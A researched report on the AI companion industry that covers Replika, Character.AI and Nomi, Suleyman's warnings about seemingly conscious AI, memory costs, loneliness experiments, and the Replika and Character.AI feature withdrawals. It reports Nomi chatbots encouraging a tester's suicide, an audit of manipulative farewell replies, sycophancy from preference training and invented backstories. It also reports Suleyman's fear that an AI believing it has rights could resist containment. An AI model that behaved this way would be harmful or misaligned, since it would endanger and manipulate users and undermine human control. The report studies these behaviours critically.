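# The AI companion industry's dependence on empathy, memory and personality

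## What companion apps sell and what Suleyman warns against

A companion app is a product whose main purpose is an ongoing social or romantic relationship with an AI character. The user writes or speaks to the character, often daily, and it replies like a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A large language model produces the replies, as it does in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companion apps differ from these assistants in the features their makers build around the model and in their advertising, which mostly promotes persona, memory and warmth.

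Persona means the name, traits, history and manner of speaking that a company or user tells the model to keep, or that the company trains into it. Memory means whatever lets the app use earlier conversations in a later reply, such as recent text, summaries or stored facts. Neither term implies an inner life, since a persona can be a paragraph of instructions and a memory can be one line in a database.

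In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, named empathy, memory and personality among the ingredients of a kind of AI he thinks nobody should build. He was writing about AI in general, but his argument applies most directly to companies that sell these features as the product.

### Replika, Character.AI and Nomi

Replika belongs to Luka, a company that Eugenia Kuyda founded. Basic use is free. The Pro subscription, by Replika's own description, lets the user set the relationship to "Romantic Partner", see messages and photos that the free version blurs, and talk by voice. Replika advertises the higher Ultra plan as having "elevated emotional intelligence" and letting users save memories and see which ones the app uses in a conversation. Luka does not post its prices online. *Replika AI pricing 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, collects user reports of roughly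 $19.99 a month or $69.99 a year for Pro. It also gives a total of over 42 million users, but does not separate active users from people who signed up once and left.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 and, according to Contrary Research, returned to Google in August 2024. The early characters included travel planners and language tutors. Users now make most of the characters, over 18 million according to a 2026 complaint from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, including celebrities, fictional figures and original creations. A January 2026 complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General quotes the company's marketing: "Characters are good at pretending to be real". Chat is free and carries ads. A subscription, c.ai+, costs $9.99 a month and, according to the investment research firm Sacra, includes faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls. eesel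 AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026* also lists a yearly price of $94.99, ad removal and access to newer models. Character.AI therefore charges mainly for improvements to its free chat, while Replika charges for romantic interaction.

The newest figures for Character.AI come from a sworn declaration its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed in October 2026. Adams said the app had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The 20 million figure in both states' complaints looks older; Sacra dates it to early 2024. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether the new numbers predate the company's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s, which makes the two hours a day hard to interpret.

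Character.AI is also being sold. It has been in Chapter 11 bankruptcy since October, and in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the bidder is backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The sale still needs court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close it around the end of the month.

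Nomi, made by Glimpse AI, is by far the least documented of the three, and the available records of its price and user numbers don't allow a useful comparison with the others. It is known for its memory. Robo Rhythms' *Is Chai AI Premium or Ultra Worth Paying For?*, a blog review of the rival app Chai, uses Nomi as its example of persistent memory. Chai carries forward only what fits in the model's context window, the text it can read at one time. The reviewer thinks that is fine for a single session but a dealbreaker for anyone who wants something that builds over time.

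### The ingredients of seemingly conscious AI

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and then, in 2022, Inflection AI, whose chatbot Pi was an attempt at emotionally intelligent conversation. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) coined the term "seemingly conscious AI" for a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness but, in his view, is not conscious. He compares it to the philosophers' zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. He calls the question of whether any AI really is conscious a distraction for now, because people will react to what the system seems to be.

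He lists eight things such a system would need:

1. Language that is fluent, persuasive and emotionally resonant.
2. An empathetic personality, which developers can already produce by prompting a model or by training it further after it has learned to predict text.
3. A long and accurate memory of past interactions.
4. A claim of subjective experience, meaning talk about what it likes and what a past conversation felt like.
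5. A sense of self that persists from one conversation to the next.
6. Intrinsic motivation, or the look of it: reward functions that make the system behave as though it had desires of its own, such as curiosity.
7. Goal setting and planning, so that it can break a vague task into steps and adjust as it goes.
8. Autonomy, the permission to use tools and resources with few human approvals.

Much of this depends on memory. A chatbot might say in March that it likes rain, and without memory the same model may say in June that it hates rain. If the software can retrieve the March remark, the model can repeat it, and an arbitrary string of words begins to look like a preference. Suleyman describes the accumulation of such remarks as the beginning of a claim to subjective experience. In his account, the apparent sense of self comes from that claim combined with a continuous memory. He asks how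 it would feel to delete a system one had owned for some time.

Suleyman thinks existing technology can combine all eight because none requires a scientific breakthrough. A developer needs paid access to a large model, instructions in plain English, basic tool use and ordinary code. By 2025, context windows of a million tokens (word fragments) gave models a large working memory. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can teach it which part of its memory to consult and when. He said some of the pieces might take two to three years to mature. Because no special training run is necessary, anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could build such a system, and others could easily copy it.

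Companion apps were already selling part of what Suleyman forecast before his essay appeared, including fluent language, an empathetic manner and at least some memory. Planning and autonomy matter much less to these apps, because a character can seem like a person to its user without being able to book flights. A companion app might therefore get most of the effect from the first half of his list.

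### What he fears

The essay opens with what Suleyman calls "psychosis risk", the worry that people lose touch with reality in long exchanges with chatbots, and mentions users who fall in love with an AI or believe it is God. His central worry is that attachment will lead people to believe AI is conscious, and then to campaign for its welfare, rights and even citizenship. Opponents could not refute them, he argues, because nobody can directly observe another being's consciousness and scientists have no agreed test for it (he cites a survey listing 22 theories of consciousness). He warns that such campaigns would further divide societies already arguing over identity and rights, and draw concern away from humans and animals.

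Suleyman's evidence is weakest for the claim that attachment to an AI leads people to believe it is conscious. He reports that consciousness researchers receive a growing number of emails asking whether a chatbot is conscious, and he cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. The emails are telling but anecdotal. The survey is evidence that people want company from AI, but they can want and get that company while knowing they are talking to software. Suleyman himself labels the argument highly speculative.

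### Which features he would forbid

Despite these warnings, Suleyman writes that he is "fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable". He argues that developers should build AI "that maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness". This is difficult because several items on his list are both useful and markers of consciousness.

Suleyman argues that an AI should never present itself as anything but an AI. It should not claim experiences or feelings such as shame, guilt, jealousy or the desire to compete. It must not play on human empathy by claiming that it suffers or wishes to live independently of people. He also says companies should not claim that their systems are conscious or encourage the idea.

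Suleyman is less critical of most of the capabilities on the list. He writes that they "aren't negatives per se" and that, done right and with many caveats, future systems ought to have them. An AI that remembers its user and can act is more useful than one that cannot. Memory, warmth, planning and autonomy worry him when a developer combines them so smoothly that the AI seems like a person. To counter that impression, he proposes that models state plainly that they are not conscious and that developers build in moments that break the illusion of a single, continuous person. He suggests that the law might have to require these measures.

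A stable persona does not fit neatly into either of these two groups. Suleyman's slogan, "personality without personhood", permits a character with a name and a sense of humour. Yet he also wants developers to emphasise discontinuities, and continuity is a large part of what a Replika or Nomi subscriber pays for. Romance is even harder to fit in. Under his rule a companion could remember a birthday, ask how the job interview went and answer kindly, but it could not say that it had missed the user, was jealous or was in love. It is hard to see what Replika's "Romantic Partner" setting would offer without such lines.

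### Seth, Rossi and the case of Copilot

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Suleyman quotes in the essay, agreed that seemingly conscious AI should be avoided but objected to the word "inevitable". Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’*, quotes his reply, in which he called conscious-seeming AI "a design choice" and urged technology companies to handle it with great care. The two are closer than the exchange suggests, because Suleyman also wrote that such systems will exist only if somebody engineers them. He thinks somebody inevitably will, because the tools are so cheap. Seth's point still applies to established companies such as Luka and Microsoft, which can choose not to sell a chatbot that pleads for its life even if a hobbyist could build one.

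Francesca Rossi, who leads responsible AI at IBM, told IBM's own publication that a developer can add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and that seemingly conscious AI appears when they are combined. If she is right, a company could build what Suleyman warns against through a series of sensible product decisions, without intending to. His rule would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector who checked each feature separately would find nothing wrong.

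Rossi's remedy goes further than Suleyman's. She wants designers to make chatbots look like assistants rather than companions and to put utility ahead of persona, and she asks whether a chatbot should speak in the first person, apologise or express empathy at all. The same IBM article mentions proposals to limit memory across sessions so that a chatbot seems less like a lasting personality. It also credits Suleyman with urging developers to remove phrases such as "I think" and "I feel". His August essay does not ban these phrases, though its ban on claimed feelings would rule out many uses of "I feel". IBM can more easily take the stricter position because, by Rossi's account, it deploys AI for specific jobs in banks and government agencies rather than selling companionship.

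Nolan reports in *Fortune* that Suleyman's own team had been making Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, more emotionally intelligent. The team gave it humour and empathy, taught it to recognise people's comfort boundaries, and added pauses and inflection to make its voice sound more human. This does not strictly break Suleyman's rule, because he accepts an empathetic personality in moderation. But how the rule applies depends heavily on the judgement of the company applying it, which has a commercial motive. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people want the most authentic-feeling experience, and that companies get them to use a product most often by providing it.

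### The harder line of 2026

Suleyman (2026) returned to the subject on 16 September 2026 in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, this time attacking Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He objects to its "constitution", a training document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He calls the reasoning circular because a model trained on text that expresses doubt about its own inner life will repeat that doubt, so the repetition isn't evidence of anything. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*, notes that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had said earlier in the year that he was "open to the idea" of AI becoming conscious.

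Since 2025, Suleyman has come to state as fact that AIs are not conscious, and he now argues that consciousness very likely requires a living body. His gravest fear has also moved from social division to loss of control. He writes that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to contain. In November he warned against trying to build conscious machines at all (Christopher, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*). According to the Israeli news report *זה יהיה חסר אחריות* (ynet, 2026), he also called for developers to halt training if signs appear that a system can feel or suffer. That call is a little at odds with the September essay, because in making it he concedes that such signs could appear.

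The point about circularity applies well to companion apps, although the newer statements are not aimed at them. A character whose instructions describe it as lonely will tell its user that it is lonely, and the user learns only what the instructions contained. Suleyman now also counts acting "like a colleague or friend" among the human traits he objects to in Claude, which is in tension with his earlier hope, not since withdrawn, for the most supportive companion imaginable.

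Suleyman's 2025 rule would let a companion app's character keep its name, its kindness and its record of the user's life as long as it stopped claiming to feel, while Rossi's would stop it from being a companion at all. Under either rule, Luka would lose something it charges for, and Character.AI would lose the pretence of reality it has used as a selling point. Would people still pay for a companion app without these features?

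## How memory, personality and empathy keep people using companion apps

### Memory

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the app assembles a prompt, the text the model uses to generate its answer. If the companion seems to remember the user's birthday, the app has put the birthday into the prompt.

The easiest approach is to paste the last few dozen messages into the prompt, which lets the companion follow the conversation until older messages drop out to make room. To keep some of the older material, the app can have a model summarize it. Or it can store separate facts in a database, such as that the user has a sister called Ana or hates flying, and add the closest matches to each new message to the prompt. Convai's *Long Term Memory*, a technical post from a company that makes talking game characters, recommends combining retrieved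 memories with the latest messages because this makes the prompt shorter, cheaper and faster to process.

Replika describes its memory as layered. Users can read, add or delete stored facts in a Memory tab, but they cannot see a second system that also shapes replies by drawing on patterns in the overall conversation history. According to Replika's *Profile Information*, the app usually keeps favourite books, music and films, hobbies, and the friends and family a user mentions. The company advises users to let the system run automatically and to delete memories only when necessary. It also says that memory works without "retaining a permanent record of your conversations", which is hard to reconcile with the hidden system's use of conversation history.

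Nomi's makers use more computation to address the same problem. In TechCrunch's *Nomi's companion chatbots will now remember things*, Alex Cardinell, who runs Glimpse AI, compares the app to OpenAI's o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Nomi uses the extra time to review past interactions, a process he calls "chain of introspection, or chain of memory". Nomi also has a Mind Map, which links information over long periods. A reviewer for Nerdbot had to add entries by hand because a new user's map is nearly empty, so the feature is most useful to people who have already used the app for a while.

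Besides forgetting things, a companion app can bring up details that no longer matter or make up a shared past. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI characters, eight of them specifically about memory and mostly about Chinese apps such as Xingye and Doubao. One user liked it when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. But the same user was also asked "are you okay?" while happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood, and was reminded of a cold from weeks before. The low mood and the cold were real, but the software had no good way to judge whether they still mattered. Another user had to correct a romantic backstory that the software had invented.

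Guo and colleagues wrote instructions for a model to check whether a memory is still true, permitted and useful before mentioning it. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points across 400 pairs. In a smaller follow-up, the margins shrank to about 6 and 8 points when the comparison replies were also generated with the general conversational advice. No human users have rated the replies.

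### What memory costs

Suppose a user and a companion have 200 exchanges of 100 tokens each, counting the message and the reply together. The whole conversation is 20,000 tokens long. If the app resends the full history every time, the model processes 100 tokens for the first exchange, 200 for the second and 20,000 for the last:

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100 × 20,100 = 2,010,000 tokens.

That is about a hundred times the length of the conversation. The total grows with the square of the number of exchanges, so a chat twice as long needs about 8 million tokens.

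Caching removes most of the repeated work. The prompt for exchange 150 begins with the same text as the prompt for exchange 149, so the computer can save its intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. Ideally, it does these calculations only once for each of the 20,000 tokens. But the saved calculations take up scarce chip memory, and the model still has to read them for every new word. Caching also works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so an app that inserts newly retrieved memories near the top has to recalculate everything below them.

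Summaries shorten the prompt itself. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, built a companion that updated its notes after every ten user messages and kept them under 200 words, or roughly 300 tokens. If an app sent such a summary with the latest ten exchanges, no prompt in the example would exceed 1,300 tokens, and 200 replies would take at most 260,000. Writing the summaries would add about 30,000, bringing the total to around a seventh of the original. But when a summary runs out of room, the model must drop whatever seems least relevant, and the jasmine would probably be among the first details to go.

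### Personality

A persona usually starts as a paragraph of instructions at the top of the prompt. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told the model that it was a companion named Jessie, "creative, interesting, very talkative", who could talk for hours. Commercial apps let users write part of this text through menus. Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who tests chatbots, gave his Nomi girlfriend a romantic relationship type, an intellectual streak and an interest in Dungeons & Dragons, as Eileen Guo (2025) reported in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* for MIT Technology Review. Replika users can choose a name, a gender and a backstory for their companion. Replika says that changing the name or gender leaves the memories intact.

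Companies can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the manner they want. This costs more than writing a prompt, but the manner becomes the model's default and doesn't depend on an instruction that the rest of the prompt can weaken.

Personas drift partly because the original paragraph describing the character is a small part of the text after a few hours of chat, and a model tends to continue the style of the most recent messages. A sarcastic character with an earnest user may gradually turn earnest. A character can also revert to its original description. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed had taken a fictional student through two years of story in which his grades improved, but the software then made him a poor student again, as he had been in the original set-up.

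Changing the model can alter a companion even if its written persona stays the same, because two models will respond differently to the same description. Replika combines its own language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue. Its developer, Luka, can therefore change a companion's manner by adjusting the mixture, and a supplier could do so by retiring a model.

### Empathy

Developers make replies warm partly by prompting the model for warmth and partly by training it on people's preferences. Raters compare possible replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People tend to prefer replies that take their side, so this training can also teach a model to flatter and agree. Glimpse AI told Guo that it teaches its AI to "actively listen and care about the user", but did not explain how.

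A companion's tendency to agree becomes dangerous when the user proposes something harmful. In early 2025, two Nomi companions, one of them on default settings, encouraged Nowatzki to kill himself when he raised suicide as a test. The company's support staff told him they did not want to censor the AI's "language and thoughts". Nowatzki's explanation that the first companion was a "yes-and" machine is plausible, but it does not excuse the lack of a reliable safeguard for conversations about suicide.

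The best evidence that warmth does users some good comes from the loneliness experiments. De Freitas and colleagues first had people spend 15 minutes talking to an AI, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the AI group, because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly over a confusing comprehension question. The results held when they didn't exclude anyone over that question.

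A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested the role of feeling heard, the sense that someone has understood you and listened with respect. All the participants talked to GPT-4 for 15 minutes, but the researchers gave it different instructions:

| Version of the chatbot | Fall in loneliness (points of 100) | Feeling heard (of 100) | Perceived performance (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
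| Unemotional general assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the gap between the companion and the assistant as the chatbot's perceived competence did. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to feeling heard. The companion also had a human name, while the assistant said it was processing a request and had a label on every message saying an AI had written it. Warmth probably explains most of the gap, but the experiment didn't isolate it from these other differences.

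The experiments also do not establish a lasting benefit. In a week-long version, the 314 people who finished had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before each day's chat and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also fell gradually in a control group that only filled in a daily questionnaire, and the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

### Separating warmth from memory

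Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025, revised February 2026) came closer to separating the effects of memory, personality and empathy. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the model's internal calculations to set its warmth at one of five levels. They independently varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use earlier chats.

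Participants rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable on 100-point scales, but no more helpful. Their lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. But people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher with the warmer versions and grew faster, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking". Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health, which suggests that the relief De Freitas's team measured may last little longer than the chat.

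Access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. Memory also made little difference in *Tailored to you* (2026), which compared a model with memory, a model personalised through a survey and an ordinary model. Closeness grew over the sessions in every group, and the final averages were nearly identical, at 4.18, 4.22 and 4.16.

Neither trial supports the idea that memory quickly makes people like a chatbot more or feel closer to it, which is awkward for an industry that advertises memory so heavily. Memory may matter more over months than weeks, or to people who chose their companion and want a shared history with it. Guo's interviewees did care about memory.

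The warmth results are also compatible with Suleyman's compromise. The traits Kirk's team varied included humour and interest in the user as well as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and people preferred a moderate amount to the maximum. A company might therefore be able to drop the claimed feelings and keep much of the appeal, though Kirk's team didn't test that version.

### What companies charge for

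Replika charges for parts of all three features. Besides its Pro and Ultra subscriptions, it sells an in-app currency called gems. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says users buy gems mainly with real money and spend them on clothes, room settings and personality traits. According to Mozilla's privacy review *Replika* (2024), the romantic upgrade also unlocked new topics of conversation and the option to change the avatar completely.

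How an app makes money affects what the company wants from its users. A subscriber who chats for five hours pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes and costs more to serve, so a subscription business needs renewals more than long sessions. Advertising revenue, by contrast, grows with time spent in the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports ads in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, and paid extras in five of the six apps it examined. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

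Memory gives users a reason to renew because those who leave have to start again elsewhere. Replika uses levels to show users how far their companion has developed. According to a Replika help page, the companion should know its user noticeably better by level 30 and is usually "quite well established" around level 50. The page also says that "more interaction means a happier Replika", which suggests that continued use is good for the companion.

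Many users still leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who responded again, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. It is not known how many of the other 743 had also quit.

### When users say goodbye

People often say goodbye before ending a chat with a companion, so the app can reply before they leave. To study these replies, De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 from each of six apps. A GPT-4o script played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it had to leave, though the researchers call these "real farewells". Two coders then looked for replies that used guilt, neediness, curiosity or pressure to delay the exit.

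| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to about 31%. The audit also can't establish that anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive boyfriend persona may be clingy because its creator wrote him that way. This explanation applies less to Replika, which offers a single companion shaped by the company.

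The tactics keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, participants chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite goodbye, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the AI wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and enjoyment explained none. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, this tactic worked equally well after a five-minute chat, so it does not require an established bond.

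Needy replies made people more inclined to quit. When 1,137 people read sample replies from an imaginary app, their intention to stop using it averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The teaser about one more thing produced no similar increase. A company interested only in revenue would therefore do well to drop the pleading and keep the teaser. But these were intentions about a fictional product, and an attached user might react differently to the same plea.

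Some companies reportedly try again to keep users when they delete their accounts. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of users' accounts of dependence, one person describes an account-deletion message that invoked "the love that we shared". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, advises that an AI should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. Flourish shows that a companion app can follow this advice. The audit has no revenue figures, so it doesn't show whether an app can do so and earn as much as Replika.

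### Attachment and belief in consciousness

People clearly don't need to believe an AI is conscious to become attached to it, though Suleyman fears that belief will follow. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares companions with other things people become attached to, including pets, celebrities and objects. Hardly anyone who is attached to a childhood blanket thinks it is conscious. Unlike a blanket or most celebrities, a companion can ask the user for care.

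People in the experiments also responded socially to companions they knew were software. In the first loneliness study, De Freitas's team told some participants that their AI partner was a human. The 32 who believed it got about as much relief from loneliness, relative to the spread of scores, as those who knew they were talking to software. In the farewell experiment, people who knew they were talking to an AI still softened their goodbyes, and one told it to "take care of yourself too". A participant in the week-long study enjoyed having "someone (or something...I guess?)" listen.

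Surveys of companion users provide limited evidence about whether they think their chatbots are conscious. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users rated their chatbot higher on personhood than ChatGPT users did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference is sizeable, but it concerns how person-like the chatbot seems, and people who choose Replika may already have been more inclined to see a chatbot as a person. The survey's questions about sentience were about whether AI might ever become sentient, so they don't show how many users think their own Replika already is.

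Kirk and colleagues report that four weeks of conversation shifted participants' beliefs about consciousness in AI generally, which is different from believing that one's own companion has feelings. Companies can also encourage such beliefs directly. Guo reported that Glimpse AI's website described Nomi as a companion "with memory and a soul".

Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI may reduce their goodwill toward the company, even if they never believed otherwise. *CompanionSim* (2026) asked Americans to rate chatbot behaviour and found that a chatbot's statements about being an AI made it less likeable and lowered trust in its competence.

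## What happened when Replika and Character.AI withdrew features

Short experiments with unfamiliar chatbots are a poor guide to what paying customers do when a company removes a feature they already have. Luka removed erotic roleplay (sexual text exchanges with the companion) from Replika in February 2023 and restored it for existing users in March. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

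### Replika without erotic roleplay

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika users in Italy. Replika had no real age check, and the Garante objected that children could receive sexual replies. It also thought an app designed to influence people's moods put emotionally fragile users at risk. At almost the same time, Replika companions began to refuse sexual conversation worldwide. Luka had not warned its users, so many of them learned of the change when a companion that had played their girlfriend or husband refused them.

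Only subscribers had access to erotic roleplay, so Luka had withdrawn a feature people were paying for, some through lifetime subscriptions. One Reddit user compared this to removing guns or cars from Grand Theft Auto. But free users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed, so the new filters may have altered more than the sexual content.

Given the timing, the Italian order is an obvious but incomplete explanation for the removal. It applied only to Italy and was largely about children and personal data, whereas Luka removed the feature for adults in every country. Kuyda's explanation was that the company could not yet make unfiltered chat safe. Both explanations could be true, because a regulator's complaint about sexual replies to children would push a company to deal with a safety problem it already knew about, and filtering everyone's chats is quicker than building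 a reliable age check.

In late March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the earlier version. Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". This is hard to reconcile with the safety explanation, because Luka was restoring the kind of chat it had just described as too difficult to make safe. The decision looks more like a concession to angry customers who had already formed a relationship with their Replika. New users did not get the same option, so Luka was at least willing to try selling Replika without that kind of chat.

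In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no age verification at the time of the 2023 order. It also judged the age checks Luka had added since then inadequate. Replika survived the fine and the backlash, and as of 2026 it still sells the "Romantic Partner" setting. Luka does not appear to have published subscription or revenue figures for the weeks of the removal, so outsiders can't tell how much money it lost.

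### How users reacted

Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher whose team ran the loneliness and farewell experiments, also studied the removal. He is not Daniel De Freitas, who co-founded Character.AI. His team collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Software labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral and identified its main emotion. The researchers took 3 February as the date of the change.

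| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund (total) | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with phrases linked to poor mental health (total) | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

People were posting far more of every kind of post, so the share of negative posts is a better measure than the number. The share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, a very large gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. It also fell by 4 points around another Replika update in June 2023. On almost every remaining day of February, the forums were more negative than before the change.

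The software mislabeled some jokes, nostalgic posts and tips for getting around the filter as joyful, so the researchers read 100 of the sad posts themselves. Sixty tied the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it altogether. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, and in 32 of them the users blamed their struggles on the changes.

The Reddit posts are good evidence that the removal hurt some users badly. They can't establish how many, because people who join a Replika forum are unusually devoted, and those who didn't mind the change or quietly cancelled had little reason to post. The posts are much weaker evidence about Luka's income than about its customers' feelings, since users who mentioned refunds may not have cancelled their subscriptions.

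### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and his colleagues think users grieved because of identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion after an update is no longer the same individual. Replika's users felt that they had lost someone, whereas customers of a video app that drops a feature just have a worse app.

To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold towards them. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 with the unchanged companion and 51 with the cold one. In a statistical analysis, the perceived break in the companion's identity accounted for most of the difference. As with feeling heard in the loneliness study, this analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment.

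Half the participants also read that they could go back to the old version, as Replika's earlier users eventually could. This lowered average mourning from 51 to 39 among those with a cold companion, but raised it from 8 to 16 among those whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A company that advertises the option to go back may therefore alarm customers who had noticed nothing wrong.

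Updates that make the software better can cause the same trouble. Another 302 users imagined one of three updates:

| Imagined update | Perceived break in identity (of 100) | Mourning (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change in how the companion thinks and acts | 18 | 14 |
| Much better understanding of language and emotion | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk with over 8,000 other users and love more than 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

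People agreed that the last two changes were technical improvements. Yet even the one with no obvious drawback made the companion seem less like the same individual, which is a problem for a company that wants to replace an older model with a more capable one.

Another survey asked 120 Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, compared with other things. The researchers recruited them from Replika's official forums with the help of the company's chief executive. Respondents expected to mourn their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite brand (47) and less than a pet (75), but to be no more disappointed than if they lost a favourite app or car. This difference between mourning and disappointment supports the idea that users have a relationship with the companion as well as liking the product, at least among people devoted enough to join the company's forums.

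None of this research tests the loss of memory. Luka removed sexual content but left the companions' stored facts alone. It didn't set out to remove empathy either, but a partner who suddenly refuses intimacy can easily seem cold, and nobody can separate the loss of sex from the loss of warmth using the Reddit posts. The experiment with the cold companion comes closer to Suleyman's concerns because it took away only warmth and closeness, but its participants were guessing how they would feel about a hypothetical update.

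### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI withdrew a more basic feature than Luka did, but from a smaller group of users. The app is built around open-ended chat, in which users talk freely with a character instead of following set stories or games. In October 2025 the company said it would limit under-18s to two hours of this chat a day and end their access to it from 25 November, according to Sacra.

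Roughly a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts belonged to people who said they were minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that 2.1 million accounts had a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the total at over 21.6 million, citing a notice the states filed in court. The true share of minors among active users could be quite different, because some accounts are dormant and teenagers have an obvious reason to lie about their age.

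Neither the company nor an outside firm seems to have published figures comparing use or revenue before and after the ban. Monthly users appear to have fallen from more than 20 million to about 12 million, but neither figure has a firm date. If minors made up a tenth of the 20 million and all of them left, they would account for 2 million of the 8 million lost users. Minors would have had to make up 40% of the app's users for the ban to explain the whole fall.

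The ban is also a poor test of whether customers would accept a less personal companion. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for teenagers entirely, rather than offering them a companion that remembered less or claimed fewer feelings. The ban did not change open-ended chat for adults.

### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies, the company that owns the app, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Adams's sworn declaration contains the most detailed account of its finances. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the main figures from the news site 404 Media:

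| | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Compute, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million, or about $2.5 million a month |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
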